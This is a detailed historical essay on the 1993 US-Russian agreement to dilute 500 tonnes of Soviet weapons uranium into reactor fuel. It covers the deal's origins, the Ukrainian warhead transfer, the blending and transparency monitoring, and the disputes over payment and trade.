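# Megatons to Megawatts: the conversion of Russian weapons uranium and its use as a model for AI

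## How the uranium deal came about, 1991–1994

Under the Megatons to Megawatts program, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its nuclear weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, and the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity between the first shipment in 1995 and the last in 2013. Russia received about $17 billion, according to the journalist Tuhus-Dubrow in *The Little-Known Nuclear Deal That Could Help Our Climate Crisis*.

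Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope U-238. Only 0.7 percent is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in bombs and ordinary reactors. Enrichment plants raise that share. American power reactors run on uranium with about 4 to 5 percent U-235, while the Russian weapons uranium contained about 90 percent. Uranium with less than 20 percent U-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

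HEU is the hard part of a simple bomb. The Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of it down a gun barrel into another, and its designers trusted the mechanism enough to use it without a test. What a terrorist group or a poor state lacks is the enrichment plant. The industry measures and prices the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with U-235 fractions f, p and w, the work is

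SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, making a kilogram of 4.4 percent reactor fuel takes about 10 kilograms of natural uranium and 6 SWU. Making a kilogram of HEU enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kilograms and 193 SWU. Anyone who stole HEU would therefore get material that had already been through this work. The holder could also dilute the HEU to reactor grade and sell most of the work to a power company.

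### The danger in 1991

In September and October 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced deep cuts in their deployed nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 24,000 of them and very little money to dismantle them safely. William Broad recalled in *From Warheads to Cheap Energy* (The New York Times, 2014) that Moscow planned to store thousands in bunkers that experts considered decrepit, with impoverished guards of doubtful reliability.

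The nuclear workers were as much of a worry as the bunkers. Thomas Neff, the physicist who proposed the uranium sale, gave Tuhus-Dubrow an estimate of about a million people working for the nuclear ministry. They were not being paid, and many had access to weapons or weapon parts. In the *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, the Princeton physicist recalls Soviet weapons scientists who had set up a company to sell nuclear explosions as a service, with the destruction of chemical weapons as the first application. The oral history comes from AC4, a research institute at Columbia University that is collecting memories of the deal.

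Neff drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. He had visited the laboratories and thought their staff were the most disciplined part of the Soviet system, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Farewell to Arms*. He believed they would keep guarding the uranium if somebody paid their wages.

### Neff's proposal

Neff worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had moved from theoretical physics into the study of energy trade. He published a book on the international uranium market in 1984, according to the profile *Thomas L. Neff* by Columbia University's AC4. Neff (1991) proposed in *A Grand Uranium Bargain*, an opinion article in the New York Times of 24 October, that the United States buy or barter for the uranium in Soviet warheads and turn it to commercial use.

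As early as 1966, an official in Lyndon Johnson's administration had suggested burning warhead uranium in reactors. Christopher Paine, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, says he and his colleagues had already discussed dilution with the Russians as a well-known technical possibility. In the *Christopher Paine Oral History* from Columbia University's AC4, he credits Neff with working out how to feed the material into the world uranium market without disrupting it.

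Neff had also found a way to pay for the uranium. The US Department of Energy ran its own enrichment plants, which used enormous amounts of electricity, and sold the enriched uranium to power companies. In *Integrating uranium from weapons into the civil fuel cycle*, Neff (1993) argued that Russian material could replace some of that production. The department would fill its customers' orders with diluted warhead uranium, run its plants less, and send Russia the money it saved on electricity. This satisfied a 1986 law requiring any such purchase to be budget neutral. It also avoided a fight in Congress that the deal's supporters would probably have lost. In November 1991 legislators at first rejected even the Nunn–Lugar program, a modest plan to use federal money to help secure Soviet weapons. A parallel attempt by Senator Claiborne Pell to fund the uranium purchase directly also failed.

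Five days before the article appeared, Neff went to a Washington meeting on warhead dismantlement organised by the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists. Viktor Mikhailov, head of the Soviet weapons program and soon to be Russia's minister of atomic energy, also attended. Neff found him in the corridor, because Mikhailov chain-smoked and the conference room was non-smoking. Neff told Combs (2013), in *The End of the HEU Deal*, that Mikhailov immediately asked how much he could sell. Neff did not know how much the Soviets had, so he guessed 500 tonnes from what he knew of American production. To his surprise, Mikhailov said he could do it, and the eventual agreement used the same figure. The Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 tonnes of HEU for weapons, according to Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, an insider's history by a senior State Department adviser.

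Mikhailov wanted hard currency, but the form of the sale also mattered. Neff had suggested in his article that Russia could dilute the uranium partway and Americans could do the rest, and some American companies wanted to buy the weapons-grade metal outright. Mikhail Aboimov of Tenex, the Russian state company that later carried out the sale, told MIT Technology Review that those approaches could not have preserved Russian jobs. They would also have put HEU, whose exact composition was a state secret, into foreign hands. Diluting all of it in Russian plants kept the composition secret, and selling a fixed quantity meant Russia did not have to declare its total stock.

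The United States would get reactor fuel, and each delivery would contain uranium that could no longer be stolen for use in bombs. Neff also expected the money to change behaviour inside Russia. Each warhead held uranium worth around half a million dollars as fuel, so its owners would watch it closely, and the plants paid to dilute it would press for more warheads to destroy. In *Liquidating the Cold War* (1998), Neff argued that self-interest would achieve what treaty compliance might not. He conceded that money is fungible, that some of it could pay for new weapons design, and that officials in Moscow had been tempted to defend the deal to nationalists by saying it financed the weapons program. He replied that he had meant the deal mainly to keep the material out of the hands of third parties, rather than as disarmament.

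### From a corridor to a contract

Washington moved slowly, and Neff met American officials who asked why they should help an enemy. Some Russian engineers and politicians saw the arsenal as a heritage that should not be sold. In the spring of 1992, Neff wrote to Mikhailov that US officials would find it easier to respond to a Russian proposal than to make one. He later admitted to Combs that this was "stretching things a bit". Mikhailov then sent a letter, and on 21 July he met the US energy secretary, James Watkins, to propose a sale.

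Others were also pushing for a deal. Jeffrey Hughes, a former Energy Department official who worked on the deal and later wrote its history, has read the declassified record of the February 1992 summit at Camp David. In his account to von Hippel for Columbia University's AC4, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, raised the sale himself. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, objected that the United States had enough HEU. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, whom the well-connected Russian fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already briefed, replied that companies wanted it in diluted form. Timbie credits the State and Energy departments with the text that opened negotiations that summer. These accounts are reasonably compatible if each witness best remembers the events he was close to.

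Negotiators initialled a text within weeks, and Bush (1992) announced it on 31 August in *Statement on the Russia-United States Agreement on the Disposition of Uranium*. Neff remembered it as essentially the agreement that the two governments signed six months later, but one important clause changed. According to a fact sheet published by the Federation of American Scientists, the August text said that the Energy Department would buy HEU and dilute it in the United States, and could buy LEU diluted in Russia "if so agreed". By February, Russia had secured the right to do the diluting itself, as it wanted. It would sell the LEU, and shipping HEU became the exception that needed consent.

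The two governments signed the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* (the HEU Agreement) on 18 February 1993. Under the six-page agreement, Russia would convert at least 10 tonnes of HEU in each of the first five years and at least 30 tonnes a year after that, for a total of 500 tonnes in 20 years. The United States could use the LEU only for peaceful purposes. Russia would spend part of the proceeds on work such as reactor safety, environmental clean-up and the conversion of defence plants. Before anyone signed a commercial contract, the two sides had to agree on transparency measures, meaning the visits, records and instruments each would use to check the other. Either government could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

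The signatories left the price to the contract. Tenex would sell to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company that took over the Energy Department's enrichment business in July 1993. Officials and company representatives finished the terms at the State Department that May, settling the price last, at $82.10 per SWU for the first year. That price covered only the enrichment in the LEU, about two-thirds of its value. Payment for the remaining third, the natural uranium component, depended on a clause that, along with an American trade case against Soviet uranium, later almost wrecked the deal.

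The price was slightly below Neff's figure of $24,000 per kilogram of HEU, which was twice the value of gold. Each tonne of HEU yielded about 30 tonnes of LEU. At 6 SWU per kilogram of LEU, a kilogram of HEU therefore brought in about $14,800 for enrichment, or about $22,000 including the natural uranium. Over 500 tonnes, Neff's figure gives the $12 billion that both sides expected the program to be worth.

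### Why signing waited for Ukraine

The contract was ready in May 1993, but the US government would not let USEC sign it for another eight months. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Washington and Moscow both wanted them moved to Russia. Ukraine was willing in principle to give them up, but its leaders asked for security guarantees, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, a say in how the elimination was done, and compensation for the uranium. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) describes these demands in detail.

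The last of them was partly due to the same circle of American scientists. Neff had made the point about value to Ukraine's defence minister in December 1991. That month Paine and his colleague Thomas Cochran also met a committee chairman in the Ukrainian parliament, and Cochran estimated the value of the departing warheads on the back of an envelope. Paine told Columbia University's AC4 that they may have been "somewhat responsible" for the delay that followed, and that he does not regret it. At $500,000 each, 1,900 warheads would be worth a little under $1 billion, close to the sum that Deseret News' *3 way pact sets stage for ukraine disarmament* gave in January 1994 as Ukraine's prospective share.

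Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the matter between themselves. Their presidents seemed to agree on a formula at Massandra in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once, and the United States stepped in to mediate. It had leverage because Russia could not begin to earn money from the uranium until USEC signed. President Clinton was due in Moscow in January 1994, and Pifer thinks this deadline made three bureaucracies work faster than they otherwise would have.

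Ukraine ran Soviet-built reactors and needed Russian fuel for them, but Russia couldn't afford to make that fuel and give it away. So the United States paid Russia an advance under the HEU Agreement, Russia shipped fuel to Ukraine, Ukraine sent warheads to Russia, and Russia repaid the advance out of later LEU deliveries to the United States. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) required Russia to provide fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of LEU in the first ten months, Ukraine to transfer at least 200 warheads in the same period, and the United States to advance $60 million. Timbie puts the whole advance at $160 million. The three presidents signed the statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994, and USEC and Tenex signed their contract the same day.

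The last warhead had left Ukraine by June 1996. The presidents had specified that fuel and warheads should move at the same time, so neither side had to trust the other for long. Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders as part of the security assurances, but no similar exchange enforced that promise, and Russia broke it when it seized Crimea in 2014.

### Design and luck

Neff liked to say that the deal might never have happened if Mikhailov had not been a smoker. Their encounter was a fluke. Von Hippel invited Neff only because Neff happened to contact him shortly before the meeting, and Paine, who helped to run it, cannot find Neff on the old invitation lists. Mikhailov's presence was less of an accident. He had sat in on the talks of May 1986 at which American scientists won permission to set up seismometers around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and he had since worked with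 American weapons scientists on test monitoring. Because of these contacts, and because Scowcroft was listening to Velikhov by early 1992, somebody would probably have brought Washington a proposal for a uranium sale even if Neff and Mikhailov had not met.

The sale probably would not have gone through without a scheme that, on paper, cost the US Treasury nothing. Neff designed that scheme, and he also decided that the money should go to the people who held the uranium. Diplomats designed the Ukrainian settlement, which worked because there was already a revenue stream to borrow against.

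The largest piece of luck was the disorder in Russia's government. Mikhailov had to finance his ministry however he could, and for a year or two there was no functioning bureaucracy to stop him. In April 1992 Neff could walk into the Foreign Ministry without an appointment, carrying a passport and an official's business card, and be in that official's office minutes later. He told MIT Technology Review that the deal was a unique product of its time. He also acknowledged that the government, too weak to stop Mikhailov from making the deal, then had trouble overseeing how he and others carried it out.

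## Diluting the uranium and checking the work, 1995–2013

Once USEC and Tenex had a contract, Russian plants had to turn bomb parts into fuel that met American commercial standards. They began processing the metal in 1994, and in 1995 they delivered the first 186 tonnes of LEU, made from about 6 tonnes of HEU.

The work started in Seversk, in Siberia, and Ozersk, in the Urals, two cities closed to outsiders. Plants there received the uranium parts of dismantled warheads in sealed containers. Workers machined the parts into shavings, which destroyed their secret shapes, and burned the shavings to uranium oxide inside gloveboxes. They then purified the oxide chemically. Seversk added this step in 1996 because some early deliveries had contained traces of plutonium and other impurities, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit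 agency.

Seversk and a third closed city, Zelenogorsk, reacted the purified oxide with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use because it becomes a gas at modest temperatures. The down-blending happened in a pipe junction, where HEU gas from one pipe mixed with blendstock gas, containing 1.5 percent U-235, from another. *U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes the product pipe as carrying LEU at 3.6 to 4.95 percent, depending on what USEC had ordered. Plants at Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Novouralsk did this blending. Trains took the LEU to St Petersburg in cylinders holding about 1.5 tonnes each, and ships took it to the United States, where USEC passed it on to the companies that make reactor fuel.

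Natural uranium would have been the simplest blendstock, but the fuel would have failed international specifications because the HEU contained too much U-234 and U-236. U-234 is even lighter than U-235, so enrichment had concentrated both. It is highly radioactive and makes fuel harder to handle. U-236 absorbs neutrons that a reactor needs. Because it forms in reactors, Timbie takes its presence to mean that the Soviets had once enriched uranium recovered from spent fuel.

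The solution was to enrich depleted uranium, left over from Cold War enrichment, to 1.5 percent U-235 and blend the HEU with it. Depleted uranium contains little U-234. The blendstock was also twice as rich in U-235 as natural uranium, so diluting each kilogram of HEU to 4.4 percent took about 29.5 kilograms of it, compared with 23 kilograms of natural uranium. This spread the unwanted isotopes through a quarter more fuel. Two former Russian officials, Pavlov and Rybachenkov, point out in *Looking Back* that the choice also gave Russian enrichment plants work. Zelenogorsk used about half its capacity on it, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*.

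A full year's production balanced like this:

| | Tonnes of uranium | Share of U-235 | Tonnes of U-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 30 | 90% | 27.0 |
| Blendstock | 885 | 1.5% | 13.3 |
| LEU product | 915 | 4.4% | 40.3 |

About a third of the U-235 that American reactors received under the program had never been in a weapon. The program turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into 15,259 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, or about 30.5 tonnes for each tonne of the original material.

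This was a wasteful way to make fuel. Producing a year's blendstock took about 4 million SWU, and the Soviets had already used some 5.8 million to make the HEU, but the finished fuel contained only 5.5 million. Timbie concludes that the process made economic sense only as a way of getting rid of weapons uranium.

### Could Russia have reversed the dilution?

American officials often called the conversion irreversible. Sandia National Laboratories' *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (2010) says Russia agreed to "irreversibly eliminate" the HEU, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) uses the same word. That is accurate for thieves or terrorists, who have no enrichment plant.

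Russia had enrichment plants. Starting from 4.4 percent LEU instead of natural uranium cuts the work of making a kilogram of HEU from 193 SWU to about 61, with 0.3 percent U-235 left in the waste, because more than two-thirds of the work was already done in making the LEU. A state with plenty of LEU could reduce the work further by leaving 1.5 percent in the waste. It would then need about 36 SWU and 30.5 kilograms of LEU per kilogram of HEU, and the process would be the exact reverse of the blending.

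On these figures, recovering 30 tonnes of HEU from a year's fuel would have taken about 1.8 million SWU at the lower waste level, less than half of what Russia used each year to make blendstock. Its plants would have had to rearrange their centrifuges to reach weapons grade, but they had the capacity.

Exporting the fuel made the dilution harder to reverse. It went to a country that had promised to use it peacefully, and reactors then fissioned most of the U-235. Spent fuel contains about as little U-235 as natural uranium and is intensely radioactive. It also contains plutonium, but the same reactors would have produced that from any other LEU. If Russia had diluted the HEU and kept it in a warehouse, as some later proposals envisaged, it would have gained protection against theft but given up much less as a nuclear power. Russia had little motive to reverse the dilution in any case, since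 it still had about 700 tonnes of HEU by the Western estimates that Pavlov and Rybachenkov cite.

### What each side had to prove

The United States worried that Russia would sell newly enriched ordinary LEU and keep the HEU. A utility would not have cared, because the fuel works equally well. But the US government had made an exception in its trade law and displaced its own enrichment workers to remove weapons material, and fresh LEU would have removed none. The fraud would have been feasible, because Russia already used 4 million SWU of new enrichment in a year of genuine deliveries and would have needed 5.5 million SWU and about 9,100 tonnes of natural uranium to fake them all.

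*Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999) lists three things the US Department of Energy wanted to be confident of: that the HEU came from nuclear weapons, that the plants oxidised that same HEU, and that they blended it into LEU. Russia wanted to be confident that the Americans made the LEU into fuel for commercial reactors rather than enriching it for weapons. This mattered less, because the United States no longer needed new HEU for weapons and the licence of USEC's Ohio plant forbade making it from Russian LEU.

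The two governments avoided the word "verification". The Energy Department paper *HEU Transparency Program* describes the agreement as "crafted to avoid the rigid verification procedures" of earlier treaties. Negotiators signed a general protocol in March 1994 and then worked out access plant by plant in 16 technical annexes signed between 1995 and 1998.

Deliveries began in June 1995, but the first American monitors did not reach Novouralsk until February 1996. GAO calculated that a third of the LEU delivered by the end of 1998 (496 of 1,487 tonnes) had come from plants where no transparency measures were yet in force. This included everything delivered in 1995. The State and Energy departments told GAO that they had accepted this deliberately to get the material out of Russia quickly. The early deliveries also got money to Russia sooner.

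In October 1996 Russia agreed to give the Americans better access by letting them use radiation detectors, enter the stores where weapon parts arrived, and install permanent instruments on the blending pipes. In return, USEC paid Russia $100 million in December as an advance on future deliveries.

### Inside the Russian plants

American monitors could visit each of the four plants six times a year, for five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. Russia knew their names in advance because they came from an approved list of 100 people. The United States also opened a permanent office at Novouralsk in August 1996. Two to four Americans staffed it in two-month shifts and could enter the plant every day. The location made sense, since Novouralsk had done more than half of all the blending by 2005.

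GAO counted 50 visits up to March 1999, of which 35 were for monitoring and the rest for getting to know the plants or preparing equipment. *Transparency* (Benton, Decman and Leich, 2005) gives a total of 184 monitoring trips by the end of 2005, and Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* gives 359 by 2013. American records show that monitors made 22 of the 24 permitted visits in fiscal year 2005, after all the pipe instruments were in place, and were still making about 24 a year near the end. This contradicts Pavlov and Rybachenkov's claim that remote instruments eventually made regular visits unnecessary.

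The basic tool from 1997 was a portable detector with a sodium iodide crystal and a laptop. U-235 emits 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays. Uranium absorbs its own radiation so strongly that the detector registers only the surface layer of a thick, uniform sample. The count rate then depends on the enrichment and hardly at all on the quantity. Monitors could therefore confirm that a closed container held weapons-grade uranium, but could not determine how much. They took between 2,500 and 3,000 measurements a year. In the early years, at least, Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched, because the Americans were not certified to work in the plants.

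Monitors could not look at the weapon parts, whose shapes were secret, so they followed a special routine. They first measured a closed transport container to confirm that it held HEU, then an empty container belonging to the plant. After technicians moved the part from one to the other, the monitors measured both again, expecting the readings to have swapped. Once the part had been machined into shavings, they measured the tray of shavings, watched workers load them into the glovebox and light them, and put an American seal on the glovebox while the metal burned. At later stages they recorded the serial numbers and weights of containers, and sealed a random selection before shipment between sites so they could check for tampering on arrival.

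Access to plant records was also restricted. Some went to the Russian ministry for a secrecy review, which could take two months, before the Americans could have them. Others contained commercial secrets, and monitors had to copy the relevant figures by hand. Analysts in the United States compared all this information with what the monitors had seen and gave the next team questions to ask.

Checks of the blending itself were limited at first. At Novouralsk, monitors could ask for samples from the pipes up to four times a year. Russian technicians took and analysed 11 samples between February 1996 and October 1998 while Americans watched, and the results showed weapons-grade HEU going into the blend. Each analysis cost the Energy Department about $11,000. So few samples could not rule out that the plant did something else on the other days.

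### Continuous monitors on the pipes

The permanent instruments dealt with this problem. They measured the gas in the HEU, blendstock and product pipes from the outside, so Russia did not have to cut into its equipment.

To measure enrichment, a detector counted the 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays from U-235, and a second measurement determined the density of the gas from how much radiation from an outside source passed through the pipe. To measure flow, the instrument exposed the gas to neutrons from a californium source behind a shutter that opened and closed every ten seconds. The neutrons split a few U-235 atoms, and the fragments drifted along with the gas, giving off gamma rays. A detector further down the pipe picked up each pulse of fragments, and the delay gave the speed of the gas.

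The shutter on the HEU pipe also stayed closed for every other ten-minute period. If HEU was flowing into the junction, the same ten-minute pattern appeared in the product pipe, so monitors could follow U-235 from the HEU pipe into the LEU even when no American was in the building.

Russia was slow to approve the equipment, partly because it contained radioactive sources. The Americans set up a system at USEC's plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and demonstrated it to Russian regulators in 1998. Engineers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that designed the equipment, reported in *Commissioning Measurements and Experience* that they had successfully installed the first set at Novouralsk on 2 February 1999. That September, GAO reported that the instruments measured enrichment accurately but still needed adjusting to measure quantity. It also reported that the two governments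 had not agreed how to remove the data or what to do if the data did not match the plant's records.

Even when working properly, the system was designed to measure the amount of uranium only to within plus or minus 20 percent. If every error had been in the same direction, 6 of the 30 tonnes a year would have been in doubt. Analysts therefore also compared the readings with plant records and with the LEU that arrived in the United States, so anyone cheating would have had to falsify several sets of figures consistently.

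Zelenogorsk got its monitors in 2003 and Seversk in October 2004, when instruments covered all the blending for the first time. GAO had reported in 1999 that American officials were confident that HEU was going into the blend, but would not be "highly confident" that all the LEU came from HEU until the instruments were in place at every plant. By the end of 2004 Russia had already delivered LEU made from about 230 tonnes of HEU, nearly half the total. Benton, Leich and DiSabatino (2006), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program*, count all 261.7 tonnes delivered by the end of 2005 as monitored. That figure is too high, because about 17 tonnes had gone through before the measures reached the plants concerned. But the evidence of blending is strong for the second half of the program, as the same brochure reports that the instruments worked 100 percent of the time in fiscal year 2005.

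The one problem the program publicly caught came in October 1997, when the State Department refused a cylinder of LEU that did not meet the agreement's requirements. An unconfirmed press account attributed the refusal to doubt about whether the uranium came from warheads. USEC bought the cylinder in 1999 under a separate commercial contract. The refusal shows at least that the Americans were willing to turn uranium away, though the cylinder held perhaps 1.5 tonnes out of the program's more than 15,000.

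### Russian monitors in the United States

Russia could inspect the USEC plant that received its LEU (first Portsmouth, Ohio, and later Paducah) and the factories that made the LEU into fuel. It could also open an office at Portsmouth. Its monitors came much less often. GAO counted seven visits between 1996 and 1998, but Benton and two Livermore colleagues called a trip in October 2005 the fifth, so they must have defined visits differently. On the 2005 trip, seven Russians spent two weeks at Paducah and two fuel factories.

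Russia could see its LEU become fuel assemblies and review documents tracing it to a power plant, but it could not monitor the reactors. American monitoring in Russia ended in October 2013, and the last LEU reached Baltimore on 10 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). Russian monitoring in the United States lasted longer because the uranium was still moving through American plants. Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected the final deliveries to fuel factories in 2015. Russia could visit each site one last time and raise questions about the final records before the two sides ended the process.

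### What the Americans could not see

American monitors had no right to enter the four plants where Russia dismantled warheads. Their checks began after sealed containers arrived at Seversk or Ozersk. In 1999 monitors still could not watch workers cut up the warhead parts, although Russia had agreed to this in 1996. The Energy Department suggested covering the parts with a shroud, and Ozersk showed interest in a demonstration, but the ministry in Moscow had not approved it.

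In March 1998 the US energy secretary asked for more access to weapons dismantlement. Russian officials told GAO that such access belonged in an arms control treaty. Energy Department officials conceded that it would be hard to get without a treaty, because both sides would have to exchange classified information about their weapons.

Part of the difficulty was that radiation measurements could have revealed more. In 1989 the American physicist Steve Fetter took part in an experiment that measured gamma rays from a cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. He recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that Soviet weapons scientists opposed the measurement and that it was limited to five minutes. Russia classified the exact isotopic composition of its HEU, so it probably found sodium iodide detectors, which give a blurry spectrum, easier to accept. Livermore's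 program manager said, more practically, that the equipment was simple because it had to keep running in plants that Americans could seldom enter.

Nobody could therefore trace a batch of HEU to a particular warhead, or even prove that it had come from one. The pipe monitors could not distinguish weapon uranium from other uranium of the same enrichment. Inspectors saw sealed containers, of the type used for weapon parts, holding weapons-grade metal. Warheads were by far the most likely source, since Russia was retiring thousands of them, but spare parts from a store would have looked the same. Livermore wrote in 2013 that the program had assured both governments that the HEU "did indeed come from dismantled weapons", which is more than this evidence can establish. GAO discussed weapon origin only in a classified version of its report.

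To prevent the theft of HEU, it was enough to dilute it from 90 percent enrichment to 4.4 percent LEU, wherever it had come from. The program's effect on disarmament is less certain, because Russia could have sold uranium from storage and kept the warheads, or dismantled old warheads and built new ones from the HEU it still had.

### Why "20,000 warheads" is not a count

The most famous number, 20,000 warheads, comes from dividing 500,000 kilograms of HEU by 25 kilograms per warhead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures* explains that 25 kilograms is the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. The brochure is worded carefully, referring to enough material for "approximately 20,000 nuclear explosive devices". GAO likewise equates 51 tonnes with 2,040 warheads, or 25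 kilograms each.

The agency's 25 kilograms counts only the U-235 in the HEU, not the HEU's total weight. At 90 percent enrichment, the uranium would be enough for 18,000 bombs. Neff's figures of half a million dollars per warhead and $24,000 per kilogram imply about 21 kilograms of HEU per warhead, or 24,000 warheads. Warhead designs differ, and the amount of uranium in each is secret.

In its closing announcement, *Under U.S.-Russia Partnership* (2013), the Energy Department said the HEU came from "roughly 20,000 dismantled Russian nuclear warheads". The Americans had measured containers, shavings, oxide and gas for 17 years, but had never been able to count the warheads.

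## Payment disputes, 1992–2013, and attempts to repeat the deal

The transparency measures led to the refusal of only one cylinder that is publicly known, but disputes over money interrupted deliveries several times and nearly ended the program. Most of these disputes stemmed from a trade case that American uranium producers and the enrichment workers' union brought in November 1991, a few weeks after Neff published his proposal.

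### The trade case

In its last months the Soviet nuclear ministry was selling uranium cheaply. Timbie reports that the Soviet share of the American market rose from nothing to more than 15 percent by 1991, at prices as much as 70 percent below those of American producers. Some of this trade ran through a Denver dealer, Oren Benton. Fletcher Newton, a lawyer who worked for Benton, describes the method in Columbia University's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026). Benton borrowed uranium from power companies and sold it, which pushed the price down, then repaid the loans with cheaper Soviet uranium. He might sell at $17 a pound and buy the replacement at $14. He also owned the firm that published one of the industry's two price reports.

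The producers accused the Soviet Union of dumping, which in American law means selling below fair value and so injuring a domestic industry. On 23 December 1991 the US International Trade Commission found a reasonable indication of injury. The Soviet Union dissolved two days later, but the case continued against its successor states. The Commerce Department asked them for production costs, found the answers deficient, and based its calculations largely on figures from the American industry. In June 1992 it ordered importers to post a deposit or bond worth 116 percent of the value of any uranium from Russia and five other former Soviet states. Nobody could trade on those terms, so the order shut Russian uranium out of the American market in the same summer that the US government began negotiating to buy 500 tonnes of it.

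Russia and the Commerce Department settled that October with the Suspension Agreement, which suspended the case without deciding it. Enrichment from weapons uranium could enter the country without limit. Natural uranium could enter under new sales only when the American market price rose above $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that. Enrichment was easy to settle because the only American enricher belonged to the government and expected to benefit. The uranium mining companies employed fewer than 1,200 people and met less than a tenth of American demand, but the deal offered them nothing and they could use trade law to resist it.

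### The unpaid third

A power company normally bought natural uranium from a mine, had the mine deliver it to USEC, and paid USEC to enrich it. Once Russian LEU began to arrive, USEC could fill the order with that and leave the customer's natural uranium untouched. USEC paid Russia promptly for the enrichment, but under the contract it owed Russia for the natural uranium component only when it used or sold the customer's uranium, or when the program ended in 2013. The Suspension Agreement prevented a sale, so the uranium piled up.

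Neff had expected the American plants to use the unpaid natural uranium, because an enrichment plant can save electricity by processing more uranium and extracting less of the U-235 from each kilogram. The Energy Department had run its plants this way for years. But it then supplied USEC with electricity so cheaply that the company no longer had a financial reason to save it, as Neff explained in late 1998 in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. At the full rate of 30 tonnes of HEU a year, the unpaid uranium came to about 9,100 tonnes, worth some $250 million.

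A 1994 amendment allowed Russia to sell uranium if an American producer supplied half of each order, but the American half was expensive and few such sales took place. In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the displaced uranium and a separate import quota, rising from about 4 percent of the American market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. This also relieved USEC of a debt that could have reached $4 billion. Russia now needed a buyer that would hold the uranium until the quota grew. In June 1998 three Western companies, Cameco, Cogema and Nukem, provisionally agreed to do so.

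Their agreement collapsed within a month. The US government was about to sell USEC to private investors, and prospective bidders discovered that the Energy Department had given the company a large stock of uranium to make it more valuable. USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds by 2005, well over what the United States consumed in a year. Analysts cut their forecasts of uranium prices by up to 40 percent, and the three companies backed out. In May, Neff had warned the State Department and the National Security Council about the stock, but officials at the Treasury and the White House would not delay the sale.

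On 2 September 1998, shortly before a joint press conference in Moscow, Yeltsin told Clinton that he would announce the end of the deal. Clinton dissuaded him by promising a solution. Deliveries were already irregular, partly because a Russian law against the theft of state assets forbade exports without a contract for payment. By the end of the year, deliveries were 9 tonnes of HEU behind schedule. The plan for 1998 alone was 24 tonnes.

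In March 1999 the two governments and five companies signed a package that worked. The Energy Department paid $325 million for the 10,500 tonnes of natural uranium left over from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. It promised to keep this and 11,500 tonnes of its own off the market for ten years, which supported the price. The Western companies received an option on most of the future uranium, so they no longer had to risk money on prices a decade ahead. Russia could take back whatever they declined. The State Department found that uranium could be sent to Russia under a narrower set of Russian assurances than the full nuclear cooperation agreement officials had thought necessary. Such an agreement was politically impossible while Russia was building a reactor in Iran.

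The companies bought little at first. Then prices rose, and by 2002 they had committed to buying most of their share through 2013. In late 2003 Russia decided it wanted the returned uranium for its own dilution work and stopped supplying a dealer that had already promised some to American power companies. After months of talks, Tenex agreed to supply those customers itself.

### USEC's conflict of interest

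USEC was supposed to buy all the Russian enrichment the agreement called for, but it also sold enrichment from two plants that it ran itself. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, put USEC's production cost at $60 per SWU, against the $82 it paid Russia. On those figures, USEC lost $22 of profit on every SWU it imported, or about $120 million a year at the full rate of 5.5 million SWU. The purchases also financed a competitor, since the Russian ministry sold enrichment elsewhere. Falkenrath blamed the officials who had given USEC the job, not the company for acting in its own interest. He argued for keeping it in public ownership so that the government could tell it to accept lower profits.

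Critics most often cited USEC's response to a Russian offer in July 1996, when the government still owned the company. Russia offered LEU from 18 tonnes of HEU for the following year, and USEC replied that it could take 12. According to Neff, it then asked Washington to approve the lower figure without mentioning the higher one. Government pressure raised the eventual purchase only to 13.4 tonnes.

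The government sold USEC in July 1998. Late the next year, while market prices were falling and its payments to Russia were fixed, USEC asked the government for compensation for carrying out national policy. According to Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001), it asked for $200 million and threatened to resign as the government's agent. The government refused and began interviewing possible replacements, and USEC dropped the request. Timbie thinks the episode supports both sides, because the request appeared to confirm the critics' fears, but dropping it suggested that USEC would rather manage the Russian fuel than compete with whoever took over.

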